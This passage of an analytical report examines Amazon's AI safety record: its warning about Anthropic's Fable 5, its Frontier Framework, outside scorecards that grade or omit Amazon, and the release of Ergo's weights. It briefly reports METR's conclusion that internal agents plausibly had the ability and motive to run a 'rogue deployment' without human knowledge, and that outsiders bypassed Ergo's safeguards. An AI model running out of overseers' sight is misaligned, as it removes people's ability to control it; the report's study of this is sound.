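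The evidence best supports the view that Amazon's warning was sincere, though the problem was probably smaller than officials believed. Anthropic went public five months later at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so the episode did no lasting harm to Amazon's stake, but nobody could have known that in June.

### Evidence that would settle it

Several records exist, or should, that would separate these explanations.

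- **When Amazon told Anthropic, and how long it waited.** Researchers usually give a company weeks to fix a flaw before they publish it. Telling a government in private is less drastic than publishing, but a gap of a few hours would still suggest that Amazon never expected Anthropic to fix the problem itself.
- **Which other models Amazon tested.** Jassy said that he was worried about all of them. If his researchers had tried the same thing on GPT-5.5 and Nova 2 Lite and he reported those results too, the competitor theory would be nearly dead. If they tested only Anthropic's model, it would look better.
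- **What Jassy asked for.** Notes of the calls would show whether he wanted the government to restrict Fable 5 or was only telling officials what his team had found.
- **Who the other callers were.** Five calls from banks and security firms would mean something different from five calls from rival AI developers.
- **Whether Amazon stopped selling Fable 5.** Amazon had no vote at Anthropic, but it controlled Bedrock, and could have paused its own sales on Thursday without asking anyone. None of the published accounts describes it doing so. A company that thought the model too dangerous for the public would have had an obvious first step.

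Amazon keeps the details of such talks private, which is normal for a company that advises governments. But as a result, most of the people defending its motives are anonymous.

The Framework has no procedure for other companies' models. It doesn't specify whether Amazon should test a model before selling it through Bedrock, when a fault should lead Amazon to stop selling it, or who should tell the government. Amazon promises to finish testing its own frontier models before deployment, but it was testing Fable 5 in the same week that it was selling it. Amazon may have run earlier tests, since it was among the first companies to get an earlier Mythos model in April, but the finding that mattered came after the launch.

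### What Amazon said in September and November

Amazon's next public statement on AI safety came on 18 September, while AI companies were arguing over whether to slow down. A spokesperson told Reuters that Amazon does not see "a choice between progress and safety" and that models should come out "when they're ready and safe". Amazon did not call for a slowdown. Almost nobody favours releasing models before they are ready, and the disagreement is about who decides when they are and by what test.

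Amazon had an answer to at least the second part in the Framework's thresholds. But the spokesperson did not mention the Framework in the remarks at the start of Reuters' story, though they may have done so elsewhere in the conversation.

On 24 November, Moore (2026) reported in *'Get the foundation right'* that Matt Garman, the head of AWS, had said AI safety can't rely on an "emergency brake" and had urged companies to be bold in deploying AI. Moore's headline summary doesn't mention the Framework either, though Garman may have brought it up in his full remarks.

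His point is compatible with the Framework if he meant that a brake is not enough by itself, because most of the safeguards Amazon lists there are steps a developer takes long before anyone needs to stop. It would be much harder to reconcile if he meant that companies should not plan on stopping at all, since the Framework's main promise is a brake, as is the promise Amazon made in Seoul about extreme cases.

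Garman's remark describes Ergo fairly well. Anthropic could shut Fable 5 down in an evening and bring it back with a better filter, but Amazon released Ergo's weights a week after Garman spoke, and after that Amazon could no longer shut the model down.

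## Why outsiders rarely examine Amazon's own models

Amazon's best-known safety test of 2026 was of an Anthropic model, and outsiders have paid much less attention to the tests Amazon runs on its own models. Since 2023, at least six projects have graded or compared what Amazon publishes about AI safety, usually placing the company near the middle. Outsiders have much more rarely worked with the models themselves or assessed the quality of Amazon's tests.

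### Who has graded Amazon

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge made the earliest attempt at outside scrutiny in 2023, with a rapid review of company safety policies against the British government's list of good practices. The reviewers liked Amazon's account of how it guards its data centres, but marked the policy down because it did not mention model cards or commit Amazon to third-party audits. Amazon now publishes service cards and technical reports, but the Framework still doesn't commit the company to an audit.

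The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, checked the sixteen original Seoul signatories nine days after their deadline. It found that ten had not met every part of the promise and gave six an F. Its announcement names Meta, xAI and Mistral among the ten and does not mention Amazon. The tracker also appears in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, so such grades do reach governments.

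*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) grades companies on promises they made before the Seoul summit. The six companies then in the Frontier Model Forum, including Amazon, ranked in the top six. Such grading can be lenient. For example, Amazon got credit for reporting its safety evaluations because it had written that it tested for CBRN threats, although it had published almost no results.

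Stanford's transparency index measures how much a company discloses about its main model, from training data to usage. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored thirteen developers on 100 items and used Nova Premier for Amazon. Amazon cooperated by writing its own submission, as six other companies did, while Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple and Cohere declined. (One of the companies that declined said this type of transparency was not appropriate for firms that sell to businesses.)

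The closest reading of the Framework comes from the nonprofit SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The standard is deliberately high, and a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would still score only 54%.

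| What the project graded | Published | Amazon | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policies, against government good practice | 2023 | 58% | Anthropic 82% |
| Follow-through on the Seoul commitments | February 2025 | Not in the announcement | Anthropic B-, the highest |
| Follow-through on the White House promises | August 2025 | At least 60% | OpenAI 83%, Apple 13% |
| Disclosure about the main model | December 2025 | 39 out of 100 | Average 41, IBM 95 |
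| Text of the safety framework | December 2025 | 18% | Median 18%, Anthropic 34% |

The sixth project, METR's comparison of the twelve published policies, has no grades.

Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon its lowest mark, 11%, for identifying risks. Like nearly every other company, Amazon has no process for finding dangers outside the categories it has already chosen, although Stelling and colleagues note that it expects red teaming to turn up some. Amazon scored 21% on governance, higher than Meta's 15% and Google DeepMind's 12%. These scores don't suggest that Amazon's policy is good or bad enough to deserve less attention than Meta's or Google DeepMind's.

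All five graders worked from documents. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may overrate a company that makes detailed promises and doesn't keep them. None of the graders ran its own dangerous-capability tests on a Nova model, though government institutes or benchmark projects may have. METR and the firms Amazon paid examined Nova more closely, but at Amazon's invitation.

### The lists that leave Amazon out

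The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, one of the most widely reported scorecards, has not included Amazon in its last three editions. The index covered seven companies in summer 2025, eight that winter, and nine in July 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

The Future of Life Institute says it mainly chooses companies that have released the most capable models available, or that once did and are still investing in new ones. For 2026, it used the 11 April rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. It also wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

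The institute doesn't mention Amazon in this explanation, but the reason for its absence is easy to infer. Nova has never been among the strongest models, so Amazon doesn't qualify on either current or past performance. Including it wouldn't add geographic diversity either, because the list already has five American companies. Mistral, which has published no safety framework and came last, was probably included because it is the leading European developer. The institute also kept DeepSeek for one more edition, although DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time of selection.

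Amazon was also absent from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of what AI agents might do inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its researchers got access to the four companies' most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them. They concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission.

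A study like this can include only companies that give the researchers access. METR has worked with Amazon before, but it may not have asked the company this time, or Amazon may have said no. Amazon's absence matters because the study examined internal use, which the Framework has no rule about.

These lists also affect which companies journalists write about. After the winter 2025 index came out, Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned some of the worst grades possible on existential safety, and named Meta in the headline. The summer 2026 edition led to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) and, in August, eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). eWEEK presented the grades as a matter of "vendor governance", but a business using them to choose between Claude and Nova would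 have found a C+ for Anthropic and nothing for Amazon.

### Which explanations hold up

The lack of attention has four plausible explanations. Amazon's models trailed the leading ones, the company sells them mostly to businesses, it has never announced that one crossed a threshold, and its stake in Anthropic may draw attention away from them. Comparing Amazon with other companies helps distinguish between these explanations.

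| Company | Has led with its own models | Stake in Anthropic or OpenAI | Sells models mainly to businesses | On the 2026 index | In METR's 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes, among open models | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Not applicable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cohere | No | No | Yes | No | No |
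| Amazon | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Only the column about leading matches the last two columns. Six companies are a small sample, and whether a company "has led" is partly a matter of judgement, but the pattern fits the Future of Life Institute's published rule.

Meta has trailed the best closed models, yet the institute graded it D+ in 2026 and METR studied it. Its Llama models were for a time the strongest that anyone could download, and the institute's rule covers companies with that kind of past. Amazon had no such past before Ergo. So the first explanation holds only for companies that have never led, because a company that once led stays on the lists after it falls behind.

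METR's choice is harder to explain this way. xAI is on the institute's list but was not in METR's study, so access and willingness probably mattered too.

Amazon's focus on business customers explains the lack of outside scrutiny less well than it seems to. Anthropic also sells mainly to businesses, and it gets more scrutiny than almost any other AI developer. Wan and colleagues found that business-focused companies disclosed more than others. Amazon is an exception in that group, with half the 78-point average of IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs.

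Selling Nova to businesses probably does reduce attention to everyday harms. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of lawsuits claiming that chatbots from companies including OpenAI and Google encouraged users to harm themselves. If a bank's assistant runs on Nova and gives a customer terrible advice, news stories will name the bank. That would keep Amazon out of the coverage, but it has little to do with weapons or hacking.

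Amazon hasn't reported that any of its models crossed a threshold. This can't explain the lists, because the institute graded Mistral and DeepSeek, which have no published thresholds, but it may explain why specialists seldom read Amazon's reports. Wan and colleagues note that several companies had said they needed safeguards to reduce biological risks enough for release. An announcement like that gives outside researchers more to check than Amazon's statement that its models are "below all three thresholds."

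If this is right, the weaknesses that most need outside attention also discourage it. Amazon decides what counts as "material" uplift, and it tested Nova Premier with at least some of its filters on. Both make it less likely that Amazon will ever announce that a model has crossed a threshold.

The Anthropic explanation is a hypothesis, and comparisons with other companies count against its strongest version, that people assume Amazon is careful because it backs a company known for caution. Google should benefit from the same assumption, since its stake in Anthropic was projected to be only about one percentage point smaller than Amazon's at the stock market listing. Yet Google's own models get a grade in every edition of the index, and METR studied Google in 2026. Graders also distinguish Amazon from Anthropic, as Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 34% and Amazon 18%. The clearest case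 is Cohere, which has a published framework and no stake in a leading developer but is missing from the same lists as Amazon.

A weaker version of this explanation could still be true. Google's models are strong enough to attract attention whatever else Google owns, but Amazon's are not, so journalists covering Amazon and AI safety may write about its Anthropic stake instead of Nova. The June episode fits this, since Amazon made news as a tester and shareholder. Microsoft, which has a large stake in OpenAI and modest models of its own, is also missing from the table. But the lack of a leading model already accounts for both companies' absence, and the table shows no separate effect from their stakes. A study of press coverage could settle the matter by counting how many articles about Amazon and AI safety mention Nova.

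Limited access is another cause. Amazon told Stanford CRFM that it gives nobody specialised access to Nova models, meaning early, subsidised or deeper access. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and Meta, among others, disclosed that they give outside researchers free credits to use their models. Amazon disclosed no such programme for Nova Premier. Any researcher could still buy access through Bedrock, but only to the version with Amazon's filters. A graduate student with a small budget would reasonably have picked another company's model.

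### What a lack of readers costs

The Stanford entry on Nova Premier is the most detailed outside reading of Amazon's disclosures. One item requires a company to evaluate a model's risks before release and disclose the results at release. Amazon cited its threshold report, which came out more than two months after launch. Stanford withheld the point because Amazon gave figures for only two of its five risk categories and none for fairness, robustness or privacy. Even this careful reading missed the delay and the apparent error in the hacking score.

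Wan and colleagues scored companies carefully that year. Two people rated each of 1,300 combinations of company and item, and they disagreed on only about one in ten. The project checked whether information existed, and few projects check whether it is any good.

None of these projects could have examined the radiological finding on Nova 2 Lite, which Amazon published in January 2026. Wan and colleagues had already finished scoring an earlier model, Stelling and colleagues read only policies, and the Future of Life Institute doesn't cover Amazon. Specialists may have read the report and discussed it elsewhere, but no grader was responsible for asking how large the gain was or whether Amazon had repeated the test with its new filters.

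The institute's index would have covered several of the relevant questions, with separate items for controlled trials of human uplift, how hard a company tried to draw out dangerous abilities, and independent review of the results. Its reviewers would have had to decide whether the Nemesys study of Premier, which had no control group, counted as an uplift trial. The institute also surveys companies about their financial ties to each outside evaluator, and Amazon's answer could have clarified whether it pays METR.

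Because so few people read Amazon's reports, the absence of public criticism is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose a report contains a serious flaw, and each careful reader has a one-in-five chance of noticing it and speaking up. If one person reads the report, the flaw goes unmentioned 80% of the time. If ten people read it independently, that falls to about 11%. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance of a flaw should still put it at 44% after one reader has found nothing, but at only 10% after ten have. Real readers tend to miss the same things, so the true difference is smaller. Even so, outsiders can infer much more from a lack of criticism of Google or Anthropic than from a lack of criticism of Amazon.

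Amazon's history suggests that being graded affects how much it discloses. It scored 12 out of 100 in the first Stanford index, in 2023, the lowest score in the index's three editions. A year later it scored 41. By then Stanford had started letting companies submit previously unpublished information, and the average score rose by 21 points, but Amazon's rose by 29. Amazon also took part in 2025, when half of the previous year's participants did not.

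The Future of Life Institute reported in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, four of the most closely watched developers in the world, had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger line. Scrutiny made these changes visible but did not prevent them. Amazon, by contrast, apparently has not changed its February 2025 pledge not to deploy a model past a threshold without safeguards. The institute also concedes that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful, so adding Amazon to its index would lead to more review of Amazon's documents but no more testing of its models.

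### Should attention follow risk?

There is a good argument that evaluators were right to neglect Amazon, because they are scarce and should spend their time where the danger is greatest. The 2025 Stanford index took its team a year. Stelling and colleagues wrote more than 100,000 words to justify their scores for twelve companies. On this view, if METR has one month, it will prevent more harm by studying the agents inside Anthropic or OpenAI than by rechecking that Nova Premier is poor at hacking.

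For the Nova models this is mostly right, at least for expensive work such as hands-on testing, but it is less convincing for reading. A biosecurity researcher could read either of Amazon's threshold reports in an afternoon and ask for the missing effect size. Covering one more company is also starting to take less work. Wan and colleagues built an AI agent to search for company disclosures, and it found relevant information that their own team had missed on an average of 13 items per company. It missed information that the team had found on an average of 8, and people still had to discard its false leads.

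The lists don't follow risk very closely. The Future of Life Institute graded Mistral and, for one extra edition, DeepSeek, which had no top-ten model at the time. Those are sensible choices for an index that wants to cover several continents and track companies over time, but they mean that a company's presence on or absence from the list doesn't show how dangerous its models are.

Ergo changes the argument more than any Nova model did, because Amazon can't recall a downloaded copy. It is also the first Amazon model that competes to be the best in its class. If attention should follow risk, Amazon now deserves more of it, particularly on hacking, where Ergo is more likely to add to what Kimi K3.1 Pro can already do than it is in biology or chemistry.

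The published rules may not account for this. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, was not on the institute's 2026 list either. A ranking of the most capable models favours closed ones and gives no extra weight to models that their makers can't withdraw. The institute does assess whether a company protects its safeguards from fine-tuning, and Ergo would do badly on that item because outsiders have already bypassed its protections. The institute says it plans to cover more companies.

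Releasing the weights also doesn't mean that Amazon will explain how it tested the model. In the Stanford index, the open developers IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while the far more influential DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. With Ergo, Amazon could end up in either group.

Outsiders can now find out for themselves, but the release was only four days ago, so it is too early to expect results, and most university groups would struggle to pay for the hardware. Amazon could help by lending researchers computing time on its cloud. It could also answer the Future of Life Institute's survey without waiting for an invitation, since the institute publishes the questions in full.
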